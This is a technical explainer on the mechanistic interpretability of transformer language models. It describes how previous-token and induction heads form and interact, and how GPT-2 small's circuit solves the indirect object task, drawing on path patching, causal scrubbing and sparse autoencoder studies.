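- In the first of these, they recorded each head's output but added zero to the residual stream in its place. The logits then came from the token embeddings alone.
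- Next, they added the recorded outputs, which brought in every path through exactly one head, and recorded the heads' new outputs.
- Finally, they added those new outputs, which also brought in every path through two heads.

The change in loss from each run to the next measures how much the extra paths contribute. Elhage and colleagues concluded that, among the one-head paths, those through the second layer deserved the most attention. Because the attention patterns are fixed, this method can't measure the previous-token head's main contribution.

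### Replacing the attention patterns

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research and his colleagues tested the account by intervention, in a replication published as a comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues. They trained two-layer, attention-only models and found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. They then replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and compared the loss with the loss after ablating the head. They measured recovery on a scale from 0%, where the idealised head does no better than no head, to 100%, where it does as well as the real one.

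When the previous-token head was made to attend only to the previous token, the model recovered 99% of the loss difference, so the head's small departures from that pattern hardly matter for average loss. This intervention didn't change the head's OV circuit, so it doesn't test what the head writes or which later heads use it. For that, Scherlis relies on the weights, reporting that the previous-token head copies token information into a new subspace and that the induction head's QK circuit maps it back to the usual token embedding.

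The simple rule fits the induction head less well. Scherlis's idealised version attended to the first token and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches, and it recovered about 65% of the loss difference. Adding matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%. The remaining quarter or so of the head's contribution depends on attention that neither rule describes.

### Building the shift into the architecture

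Olsson and colleagues asked what happens if a model doesn't need a previous-token head. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes its key at one position with its key at the position before:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}.$$

The model learns a separate number $\alpha$ for each head, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is 0, the key at "ley" is the key for "urs". The value still comes from "ley", so a single layer can perform induction.

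Ordinary one-layer models never develop much in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues measure as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. One-layer models with smeared keys did develop it, and two-layer models with smeared keys developed it earlier than ordinary two-layer models. These results support the idea that ordinary one-layer models don't develop it because they lack access to the preceding token. They don't show where an ordinary model gets that information, because the modified architecture supplies it.

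Smeared keys also don't reproduce a two-layer induction head exactly. The Alignment Forum post *using mechanistic interpretability to find in distribution* compares a one-layer smeared-key model with an ordinary two-layer model. When the next token had occurred more than once, the smeared-key model seemed to attend mostly to the latest copy, while the two-layer model attended to the first.

### Why the published ablations don't show the previous-token head

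Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from their small models. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. But the ablations in their main table were pattern-preserving, as they explain in the appendix, so the induction head still attended to the right place after they ablated a previous-token head.

The ablations keep the attention patterns fixed, which makes sense for measuring each head's share of in-context learning. With the patterns fixed, the logits of an attention-only model are almost a sum of terms, and the term that skips all heads depends only on the current token. All in-context learning must then come from the terms that pass through heads. But testing whether induction heads need previous-token heads requires letting the patterns change.

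For most of the other heads, removing the head even appeared to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted both from ordinary statistics and by induction. If an ablation damages the ordinary prediction, induction can help more late in the text, so the measured improvement grows. A higher score after an ablation therefore does not show that the model predicts better without the head.

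Elhage and colleagues note that gradient-based attribution may overlook the previous-token head for a different reason. This method estimates a component's importance from the effect of a very small change. When an induction head gives a position attention $A$, a small change in that position's score changes the attention at a rate of $A(1-A)$. At $A = 0.99$, this rate is only about 0.01, even though removing the match could redirect nearly all of the head's attention.

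### A route through positions

An induction head in GPT-2 can also work without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of this second mechanism, which uses the numbered positions of tokens.

Suppose "urs" occurred at position 7 and has just occurred again. An earlier head attends from the second "urs" to the first and copies the first one's position, 7, into the residual stream at the second. The induction head uses this position in its query, shifted forward by one, so it attends to position 8, which holds "ley". The earlier head has the attention pattern of a duplicate-token head, and its output enters the induction head through Q-composition.

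The shift is easy to compute if the model represents positions as waves. Take a pair of dimensions that represent position $p$ as $(\cos \omega p,\, \sin \omega p)$. Rotating this vector by the angle $\omega$ gives the representation of $p+1$, and its dot product with the representation of position $j$ is

$$\cos\big(\omega\,(p+1-j)\big).$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 at $j = p+1$. A single wave also peaks at other positions, but combining waves of different frequencies can single out one position.

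The two routes should give different results in path patching. A previous-token head should affect the induction head through the induction head's keys, and a head that copies positions should affect it through its queries. The previous-token head's record at "ley" has a direct effect that is structurally zero, but the head that copies positions writes at the second "urs", where the model makes the prediction, so a direct effect of zero would be an empirical finding.

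*Induction heads—illustrated*, a walkthrough of both circuits, suggests that the position route forms less easily, largely because some models add position information only to the inputs for queries and keys. In those models, a head's values contain no position information to copy, so this route can't form unless the model reconstructs positions some other way. Its author knew of no evidence that models do so.

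The models of Olsson and colleagues handle positions in this way, and so does the model in Redwood's causal scrubbing study. Their frequent use of K-composition therefore doesn't show which route is more common in other models. GPT-2 small does use K-composition in its circuit for the task with Mary and John, so GPT-2 models don't rely on positions alone.

### How complete is the standard account?

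It is easier to show that a previous-token head matters than to show that the four steps above are a complete explanation. Redwood tested the stronger claim with causal scrubbing, in which researchers state which parts of a computation matter and feed the other parts data from an unrelated text. If the claim is right, the model should predict about as well as before.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* studied a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Head 0.0 was the previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads. Redwood measured the loss on ordinary web text, but only after tokens for which induction tends to be especially useful. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on another text raised it to 0.213. The study reports how much of this 0.053 difference each hypothesis recovers.

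In the standard account, the induction heads' values and queries should come only from the token embeddings, and their keys only from what the previous-token head copies from the position before. When Redwood tested these restrictions separately, restricting the values recovered 90% of the difference, restricting the keys recovered 79%, and restricting the queries recovered only 51%. Applying all three at once recovered 35%. Some of the researchers who wrote the original induction-head paper had guessed figures in roughly that range beforehand.

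Redwood then widened the hypothesis in stages:

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with attention patterns taken from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, but queries and keys may use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, but queries treat three first-layer heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
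| The same, but keys allow for some exceptions in the previous-token head's attention | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The gains in the queries show that the standard account leaves out rewritten versions of the current token, which the induction heads' queries use along with the raw embedding. Many first-layer heads produce these versions by attending partly to the current token. Three of them, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, often attend to earlier copies of it, which has nearly the same effect because an earlier copy supplies the same value in the first layer. Much of the missing 49% is therefore information about the current token, and some of the rest comes from the two tokens before it.

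The keys have a different problem, because head 0.0 doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". After "a" it often attends two tokens back, and at a full stop it gives more attention than usual to the full stop itself. Redwood sorted positions into typical and atypical using a few rules based on cases like these, and drew the replacement pattern from another text with a position of the same type. This raised the recovery for keys from 91% to 94%.

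The 79% recovered through the keys and Scherlis's 99% come from different tests, so they need not conflict. Scherlis made the previous-token head attend exactly one token back and left the rest of the model unchanged. Redwood gave the head an attention pattern from another text, which might not point one token back where the induction head needed it to. Redwood also removed every other source of information from the keys and counted only tokens selected for induction. So attending exactly one token back can be nearly sufficient for the previous-token head's own role, even though the induction heads' keys also use information from other sources.

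The percentages are imperfect measures of understanding. They aren't true fractions, since a scrubbed model can score above 100% or below 0%. A vague hypothesis can also score well because it leaves more of the model intact. When Redwood left the previous-token head and the three heads that attend to copies unscrubbed in the queries and keys, the model recovered 91%. Redwood preferred the final hypothesis, at 89%, because it makes more specific claims about how those heads work.

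### Intervening while the circuit forms

A finished circuit doesn't show why a model would learn a head that is useful only to another head. Gradient descent strengthens a component when that lowers the loss, but a previous-token head's output does little to lower the loss until an induction head uses it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by controlling parts of a model throughout training.

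Their two-layer, attention-only models received two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the two characters again, and had to give its label. Labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the answer had to come from the context. During training, accuracy plateaued while the models chose between the two labels at random, then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

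To measure the first layer's total direct effect in the trained model, Singh and colleagues removed the first-layer heads' outputs but gave the second layer the attention patterns and values it had in the intact run. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had helped the prediction directly, but by the end almost all of their contribution passed through the second layer.

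Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. Each could support above-chance accuracy in at least one of the strongest induction heads, so the connections were many-to-many. The induction heads were also redundant. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single one had almost no effect, although several could do well alone. In a model like this, ablating a single previous-token head could have a small total effect even if induction requires at least one.

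Singh and colleagues also found V-composition that was too large to ignore: the induction heads copied some information from the outputs of first-layer heads as well as from the embeddings. Elhage and colleagues had not seen this in their two-layer model, though both studies found K-composition with a previous-token head.

To study how the circuit forms, the group used clamping, which fixes chosen activations at the values a working circuit would have and lets the rest of the model learn. A simplified version of their mathematical model shows the reasoning. Suppose success depends on the product $abc$ of three quantities, and training minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(T - abc)^2$ for some target $T$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at a rate proportional to

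$$(T - abc)\,bc.$$

Each of $a$, $b$ and $c$ hardly changes at first if the other two start near zero, so the loss stays flat for a long time and then falls quickly. If we fix $b$ and $c$ at their final values, $a$ improves smoothly from the beginning.

Singh and colleagues applied this test to a model with one active induction head. They first gave it a perfect previous-token attention pattern from the start of training. The loss still dropped abruptly, with much the same shape as before, so learning to attend one token back was not the main obstacle. When they also supplied the copying that a previous-token head does, and kept its output separate from the original embedding, the drop took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The loss fell smoothly when they supplied the entire matching process, leaving the model only label copying to learn. It also fell more smoothly when they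 supplied the first-layer head and the label copying, leaving only the match between queries and keys to learn.

They concluded that three parts have to develop together: the first-layer head that attends to the previous token and copies it, the induction head's match between queries and keys, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier explanations had concentrated on the first two. Varying the data also supported treating matching and label copying separately. With more kinds of character, the model took longer to learn matching but not label copying. Increasing the number of possible labels made label copying take much longer to learn, but not matching.

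## How do S-inhibition heads change the answer in the indirect object task?

S-inhibition heads, like the previous-token head in an induction circuit, act mostly by changing where later heads attend. Wang and colleagues found them by tracing back from GPT-2 small's output on the indirect object task.

### The task

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object, the recipient. Wang and colleagues label four positions in the sentence. IO is the indirect object, "Mary". S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject, "John". END is the final "to", where the model predicts the next word. One can find the right answer by listing the names, discarding any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains.

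The task's sentences come from 15 templates filled with 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. Each of these words is a single token, so positions line up across sentences from the same template. The indirect object comes first in some sentences ("Mary and John … John") and second in others ("John and Mary … John"), so always choosing the name that appears first doesn't work. Choosing the most frequent name would always be wrong.

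The average logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability averages only 49%, because other words could also come next. For a similar sentence, TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook that replicates much of this work, shows probabilities of 70% for "Mary", 4.7% for "the" and 4.5% for "John".

For comparison, Wang and colleagues use three-name sentences that follow the same templates, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to".

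### The heads that copy the name

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and used path patching to identify heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the main direct contributors to the right answer. These heads attend from END to IO with an average weight of 0.59. The team guessed that they copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name mover heads.

Across 500 sentences, the correlation between a name mover's attention to a name and how strongly its output pointed towards that name's logit was above 0.81. The comparison covered both the repeated name and the correct one. A name mover that attends to "John" will therefore tend to raise the score of "John".

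"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests the copying without using the heads' attention patterns. The test takes the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP, multiplies it by a name mover's OV matrix, and converts the result to logits. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

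Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. According to TransformerLens, 10.7 alone has a direct effect of about −1.9 on the logit difference, which makes the wrong name about seven times as likely relative to the right one. It is unclear why the model has such heads, though Wang and colleagues speculate that they limit the penalty for confident mistakes.

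The name movers would copy either name, so they produce the right answer only because they attend more to "Mary" than to "John".

### Why the search turned to the queries

A name mover can't easily detect which name appears twice. According to TransformerLens, a head that gives a weight of 0.3 to each of two mentions of "John" writes much the same thing as a head that gives 0.6 to a single mention. The repetition is easier to detect at S2, where a head only has to find an earlier copy of the current token, but the result then has to reach END.

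At END, the model could use this information in at least two ways. A head could copy both names and an MLP could then delete "John", or the copying head could avoid attending to "John". If MLPs deleted "John", they should have a large direct effect on the logit difference. In the replication, nearly all the direct effect came from attention layers, and the most important heads attended to IO. This favours the explanation that the copying head avoids "John".

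Earlier heads could influence a name mover through its values, keys or queries. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because the name movers appeared simply to copy the tokens they attended to. They also set the keys aside because IO comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contains little task-specific information.

For the choice between IO and S1, there is a stronger argument against the keys. Let $q$ be a name mover's query at END, and let $k_{\text{IO}}$ and $k_{\text{S1}}$ be its keys at the two names. The ratio of its attention weights is

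$$\frac{A_{\text{IO}}}{A_{\text{S1}}} = \exp\left(\frac{q^T\,(k_{\text{IO}} - k_{\text{S1}})}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

Both names first appear before S2, and a transformer computes the key at each position only from the tokens up to that position. The keys at those first mentions are therefore the same whether the sentence continues with "John gave" or "Mary gave", so the information about which name is repeated must be in the query. This argument doesn't apply to attention to S2 itself, because the key there could encode that the token is a repeat.

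Wang and colleagues replaced each earlier head's contribution to the name movers' queries with that head's output on a three-name sentence. This patching significantly reduced the logit difference for four heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend less to the indirect object (IO) and more to the subject's first mention (S1). The four heads therefore normally reduce attention to S1, which is why they are called S-inhibition heads.

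S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from S1 through Q-composition. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51, and attend little to S1, so they must get their information about S1 from earlier heads.

### A small direct effect and a large total effect

The four S-inhibition heads also have a small direct effect on the answer. After Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, these heads were among those that directly favoured the right name.

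TransformerLens shows the same contrast on eight prompts. It uses the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at END to logits after each layer as if that layer were the last. These logits don't separate the right name from the wrong one until layer 7, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the attention heads in layer 9. All four S-inhibition heads have written to the stream by the end of layer 8, but the logits at that point reveal little of the final answer.

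The replication then measures what happens when later components can respond. Its prompts come in pairs that differ only at S2, such as "John and Mary … John" and "John and Mary … Mary". If we always subtract the score of "John" from that of "Mary", the average logit difference for such pairs is 3.55 when "John" is repeated and −3.55 when "Mary" is. The notebook runs the model on one prompt, replaces one head's output with its output on the other, and recomputes everything afterwards. It also does this with only the head's value vectors or only its attention pattern:

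| Heads | Direct logit attribution | Replace whole output | Replace values only | Replace attention pattern only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 (S-inhibition) | Small | Large effect | Large effect | Little effect |
| 9.9 (name mover), 10.7 and 11.10 (negative name movers) | Large | Large effect | Little effect | Large effect |

Head 7.3 behaves like the other S-inhibition heads but has a smaller effect. The second row is further evidence of Q-composition, because changing which name is repeated changes where the late heads attend, while the content available at each position makes little difference. The sample of eight prompts is small, and the notebook's stated aim is a quick search for suggestive evidence, but it identifies the same heads as the more careful study.

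### Separating position from token

An S-inhibition head could reduce a name mover's attention to "John" by sending either of two signals. The first, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal, identifies the name itself, so the name mover attends less to that token wherever it occurs. The second, which they call the position signal, identifies where the repeated name first appeared, so the name mover attends less to that position regardless of which name is there.

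In ordinary sentences the two signals always agree, so the researchers built sentences where the signals disagree. They made one or more of three changes to the original sentence: replacing both names with random ones, swapping the names in the first clause, or changing which name is repeated. Together with the original, this gave six sets of sentences.

They then ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with their outputs from one of the other sets, letting all later components respond to the change. The table shows the results for an original sentence of the form "Mary and John … John". The last column is a simple formula, explained below.

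| Sentence supplying the four heads' outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Measured logit difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Tom … Tom | Original | Random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Original | Reversed | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John | Reversed | Original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Tom and Alice … Tom | Reversed | Random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
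| Mary and John … Mary | Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 | −3.30 |

In the second row, for example, the heads' outputs come from a sentence in which "Tom" is repeated. The token signal would steer the name movers away from "Tom", but that name isn't in the model's input, so the signal is of no use. The position signal still points to the second name in the first clause, which is "John". The model continues to favour "Mary", but by 2.45 instead of 3.55.

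To summarise the six results, let $S_{\text{pos}}$ be 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is reversed. Let $S_{\text{tok}}$ be 1, 0 or −1 if the token signal is original, random or reversed. Wang and colleagues found that

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}.$$

The fourth row has a reversed position signal and an original token signal, so the formula gives $-2.31 + 0.99 = -1.32$. The measured value is −0.99. The position signal has the larger effect, so the model favors "John" even though the token signal still steers the name movers away from "John".

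If the signals add up, reversing the position signal should have the same effect whatever the token signal is. The formula predicts a drop of 4.62. The measured drops are 4.54 with the original token signal, 4.41 with a random one and 4.93 with a reversed one, so the effects are close to additive.

All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average. That is about 8% of the original logit difference, close to the 7% that Wang and colleagues report. Adding a constant of 0.28 to the formula would remove most of the error. The measured values may be higher because other parts of the model, which still process the original sentence, slightly favour the right name whatever the S-inhibition heads write.

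*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeats the experiment on its own sentences and allows for a constant. Its formula is

$$0.048 + 2.005\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.768\,S_{\text{tok}}.$$

The position signal has about 2.6 times the weight of the token signal, compared with 2.3 times in the original formula. The larger role of position therefore doesn't depend on one particular set of sentences.

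### Which head carries which signal?

The original experiment patched all four heads together, so its results don't show how the position and token signals are divided among them. *MIB* tests every way of assigning whole heads to the two signals. For each assignment, it replaces the chosen heads' outputs and compares the model's logit difference with the value its formula predicts. The best assignment gives the position signal to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the token signal to head 8.10.

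This division is only approximate. The benchmark also uses a method that learns which directions in the heads' outputs carry each signal, so one head can contribute to both. This method lowers the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the token. The larger improvement for the token signal suggests that head 8.10 as a whole is a poor match for that signal.

Even the lower figures correspond to a typical error of about 1.5 logits on a single sentence, so the formula describes averages much better than individual cases. Some of this error is expected because the formula does not account for the particular names or wording. The logit difference ranges from 1.72 to 5.77 even among the eight unaltered prompts in TransformerLens.

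### Why a reversed signal produces the wrong name

With both signals reversed, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from "Mary" and the position where "Mary" appears. The name movers now attend to S1 and copy "John", because they still copy whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues observed this change in attention and found that the two signals together account for the whole average difference between the name movers' attention to IO and their attention to S1.

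Reversing a signal has a different effect from removing it. In the invented example of a late head that copies names, the late head adds 3.8 to the logit difference when the earlier head's output is intact, and nothing when we remove that output. If we instead reverse the output so that it lowers the score for "Mary" by 2 rather than the score for "John", the late head lowers the logit difference by 3.8.

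A drop in performance after an ablation is weaker evidence about what a head does, because side effects of the ablation may cause the drop. Such damage might remove the model's preference for the right name, but there is no particular reason it would make the model prefer the wrong name by a similar margin.

If the whole model had processed a sentence that repeated "Mary" instead of "John", the average logit difference would probably have been about −3.55, by symmetry. Changing only the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads moved it from 3.55 to −3.16, about 95% of the way to −3.55, while the rest of the model still processed a sentence that repeated "John".

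The intermediate results also strengthen the case, because an explanation based on general damage wouldn't predict that a random token signal would cause a drop of about 1 logit, or that a reversed position signal would outweigh a correct token signal.

In this experiment, all later components could respond to the new outputs, including the negative name movers, so the −3.16 can't be attributed to the three name movers alone. The evidence that the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries comes from path patching.

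Changing the text can also make the model choose the wrong name. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names appeared twice. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual sentences. The extra sentence alone didn't cause this, because when it mentioned the subject instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the wrong name scored higher only 0.4% of the time.

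We would expect this if the model avoids repeated names. In the confusing sentences, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as to S2. But the researchers didn't trace the rest of the mechanism on these sentences, and they acknowledge that someone could have thought of the test without knowing about the circuit.

### What does the position signal refer to?

The six sets of sentences show that position matters, but not how the model represents it. The signal could give S1's absolute position in the text, its distance from S2, or its place in the order of names. Swapping the two names in the first clause changes all three.

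Wang and colleagues tested whether the S-inhibition heads' signal depends on absolute position. They took the heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which moved S1 and S2 further along but kept the distance between them the same. The logit difference only changed from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal doesn't seem to depend on absolute position. They expected it to depend mostly on the distance between S1 and S2, but this test couldn't confirm that because the order of the names also stayed the same.

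According to a later paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the dominant part of what the S-inhibition heads write amounts to an instruction not to attend to the first name, or not to the second. Under this description, the signal would depend on the order of the names, and the distance between the two mentions of "John" wouldn't matter.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes, more specifically, that the signal records whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". All 15 of the original templates join the two names with "and", so the first name is always the one before "and", and the original data can't be used to distinguish the two descriptions.

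The idea came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break a layer's output into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers applied one to the attention output of layer 5, which contains heads that feed the S-inhibition heads. They removed one feature at a time and found three whose removal clearly lowered the logit difference. All three seemed to respond to repeated tokens that had appeared earlier just before or just after "and".

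They then tested the idea without the autoencoder by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2. In one test, the replacements came from sentences with different names, extra text at the start and extra text between S1 and S2. These sentences changed the absolute positions and the distance between the two mentions but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of deleting those outputs.

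The other test changed the sentences only by replacing "and" with "alongside". The names, their order and the distance between them stayed the same, yet the model kept only 43% of the effect. This counts against both distance and simple order as full explanations. It doesn't show that "and" is the only cue, since 43% of the effect remained without it. Some of that 43% could come from the token signal, which this test left intact, or from the model treating "alongside" partly as it treats "and".

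## Which heads supply the S-inhibition heads, and by what route?

The S-inhibition heads output information about where "John" first appeared (S1), but they attend mostly to the second "John" (S2). The residual stream at S2 starts as the token embedding of "John" plus the embedding of S2's position. Neither contains S1's position, so earlier heads must have moved that information to S2.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to test each earlier head's connection to the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values. The connections to the values mattered most. Some heads had an effect through the keys, but none had a significant direct effect through the queries.

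### Four heads that write at S2

Patching into the values at S2 significantly lowered the logit difference for heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 back to S1, so Wang and colleagues call them duplicate-token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to S1+1, the token after S1 ("went" in the example), which is where an induction head would attend.

A duplicate-token head does a simpler computation than an induction head, since it only compares the current token with each earlier one. Both embeddings are available from the start, so a head in the first layer can do this. When the head attends to S1, it can read S1's position as well as the name there, because GPT-2 adds position embeddings to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues propose that the duplicate-token heads copy this position to S2. They call the result a pointer because it gives the location of a piece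 of information, not the information itself.

Heads 3.0 and 0.1 also attend to repeated tokens outside the names task, so this behavior doesn't depend on names or grammar. On 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, these two heads were among the top three of the model's 144 for attention from a token in the second half to its copy in the first. The test measured only where the heads attend, not whether they write a position.

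### How a position travels through values

Suppose a duplicate-token head at S2 gives S1 the attention weight $A^{\text{dup}}$, and an S-inhibition head at END gives S2 the weight $A^{\text{inh}}$. Leaving aside normalisation and MLPs, the S-inhibition head's output then includes the vector

$$u = A^{\text{inh}} A^{\text{dup}}\; W^{\text{inh}}_{OV}\, W^{\text{dup}}_{OV}\; x_{S1},$$

where $x_{S1}$ is the residual stream at S1 when the duplicate-token head reads it. This is V-composition. The two heads together act as a virtual head that attends from END to S1, although neither of them does so alone. The S-inhibition heads give S2 an average weight of 0.51. If a duplicate-token head gave S1 a weight of 0.8, to pick a number, the virtual head would attend to S1 with a weight of about 0.41.

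A name mover head reads $u$ in its query. This adds $u^T W^{\text{mover}}_{QK}\, x_j / \sqrt{d_h}$ to its attention score for each position $j$, where $x_j$ is now the residual stream the name mover reads. To steer the name mover towards "Mary", this term must be lower at S1 than at the indirect object.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* gives separate evidence for the route through values. When the researchers removed layer-5 features only from the S-inhibition heads' values, the same three features stood out as when they removed the features from the whole model. Two of these features mattered most when the repeated name came first in the opening clause, and the third mattered most when it came second. The features describe the output of the whole attention layer, so this result supports the route but does not link it to head 5.5 specifically.

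### The branch through the induction heads

An induction head at S2 attends to a position where an earlier head has written that the previous token was "John". In the example, that position is "went" (S1+1). To find these earlier heads, Wang and colleagues patched into the induction heads' keys at S1+1. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 stood out, and both attend mainly to the previous token. On the repeated random tokens, they had the highest previous-token scores in the model, which measure a head's average attention to the token just before the current one.

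Wang and colleagues also checked for the position-based induction mechanism that Olsson and colleagues had described in GPT-2, but patching into the induction heads' queries at S2 had no significant effect. This suggests that the induction heads rely on K-composition with previous-token heads on this task.

Layer 5 has a second induction head, 5.1, which isn't part of the circuit. The sparse autoencoder study suggests this is because 5.1 performs induction mainly when at least two tokens in a row match. On random sequences with a single matching token, 5.1 gave less than 0.3 of its attention to the token that induction would predict, while 5.5 gave it about 0.7. With longer matches, 5.1 also gave it more than 0.7. When the researchers replaced one token in longer matches in real text so that only a single match remained, 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05,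 while 5.5 still gave it 0.43.

In all 15 templates of the names task, the two mentions of the repeated name follow different tokens. In the example, "and" precedes the first "John" and a comma precedes the second. So the match is never longer than one token, which is enough for head 5.5 but not for head 5.1.

### The longest chain

The previous-token heads begin the longest chain in the circuit, which uses all three kinds of composition. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it runs as follows:

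| Heads | Attend to | Write at | What reads their output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 | The first "John" (S1) | "went" (S1+1) | The induction heads' keys |
| Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 | "went" (S1+1) | The second "John" (S2) | The S-inhibition heads' values |
| S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | The second "John" (S2) | "to" (END) | The name mover heads' queries |
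| Name mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | "Mary" (IO) | "to" (END) | The unembedding, which produces the logits |

The duplicate-token heads provide a shorter route to S2 because they attend to S1 directly, without needing a previous-token head. Their output reaches the S-inhibition heads through the same values.

On this account, the answer, "Mary", doesn't enter the chain until the final row. Everything before it concerns "John": which token preceded "went", where "John" first appeared, and where the name movers should not attend. A researcher who searched the early heads' outputs for "Mary" would therefore find little.

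Each path patching experiment tests one link of this chain and lets the change spread freely afterwards. Patching the path from head 4.11 to the induction heads' keys therefore shows that this connection affects the answer, but not that the whole effect then passes through the S-inhibition heads. The case for the full chain comes from combining these experiments.

### Where the position signal comes from

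The S-inhibition heads write a position signal about S1 and a weaker token signal about the name "John". The duplicate-token and induction heads attend to different places, but the position of S1 determines both places, so either group could supply the position signal. To test this, Wang and colleagues used sentences like those they had used to separate the two signals. They replaced the outputs of both groups at once and recomputed the outputs of the later heads.

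Replacements from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as replacing the S-inhibition heads' own outputs did. Reversing the position signal in the S-inhibition heads had lowered the logit difference by 4.54, so if that drop is the baseline, 88% would be about 4 logits. Replacements from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position changed the logit difference by less than 8% of the drop from replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs.

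This is strong evidence that the position signal originates in these two groups, though it doesn't show how much each group contributes. It doesn't isolate the route through values either, because replacing a head's whole output also changes the input to the S-inhibition heads' keys.

The result for names is more surprising, because the S-inhibition heads do pass on a token signal. They probably don't need an earlier head for it, since they attend to S2 and can copy the name from the embedding of "John" already in the residual stream there. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes the duplicate-token heads as writing both the position and the identity of the repeated name. They may write both, but the patching result suggests that the later heads make little use of the identity on this task.

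The sparse autoencoder study also supports the idea that several groups of heads write similar information. Besides the layer-5 features, it found one in layer 3 that responds to repeated tokens whose earlier occurrence was next to "and" or "or", and two in layer 6 that respond to repeated tokens or names that had earlier come just before "and". Layer 3 contains duplicate-token head 3.0, and layer 6 contains induction head 6.9. These features came out on top when the researchers ranked each layer's features by their effect on the logit difference, though they hadn't searched for features of this kind.

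### Fuzzy heads and the route through keys

The S-inhibition heads' keys at S2 determine how much attention S2 receives, and so how much of the information there reaches END. For example, if an S-inhibition head's attention to S2 fell from 0.51 to 0.25 while the values at S2 stayed the same, the position signal it passes on would be about half as strong.

When Wang and colleagues patched into these keys, they found that three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, help the right answer. Their attention patterns resemble those of the other duplicate-token and induction heads but are less clean, so the researchers call them "fuzzy". Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 but also noticeably to the tokens in between. Head 5.8 attends to S1+1 more than to any other token except the first in the text, but with a weight below 0.1. Head 5.9 attends to S1+1 and also to tokens before the repeated name. Heads 0.1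 and 3.0, which help through the values, appeared to have the opposite effect through the keys.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the fuzzy heads amplify the position signal that the other heads write, which is consistent with the mathematics of attention.

Head 0.10 didn't stand out in the test with repeated random tokens. On ordinary web text, it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier occurrence. A test on random tokens would miss a head that responds mainly to names, so head 0.10's poor score isn't strong evidence against its role in this task.

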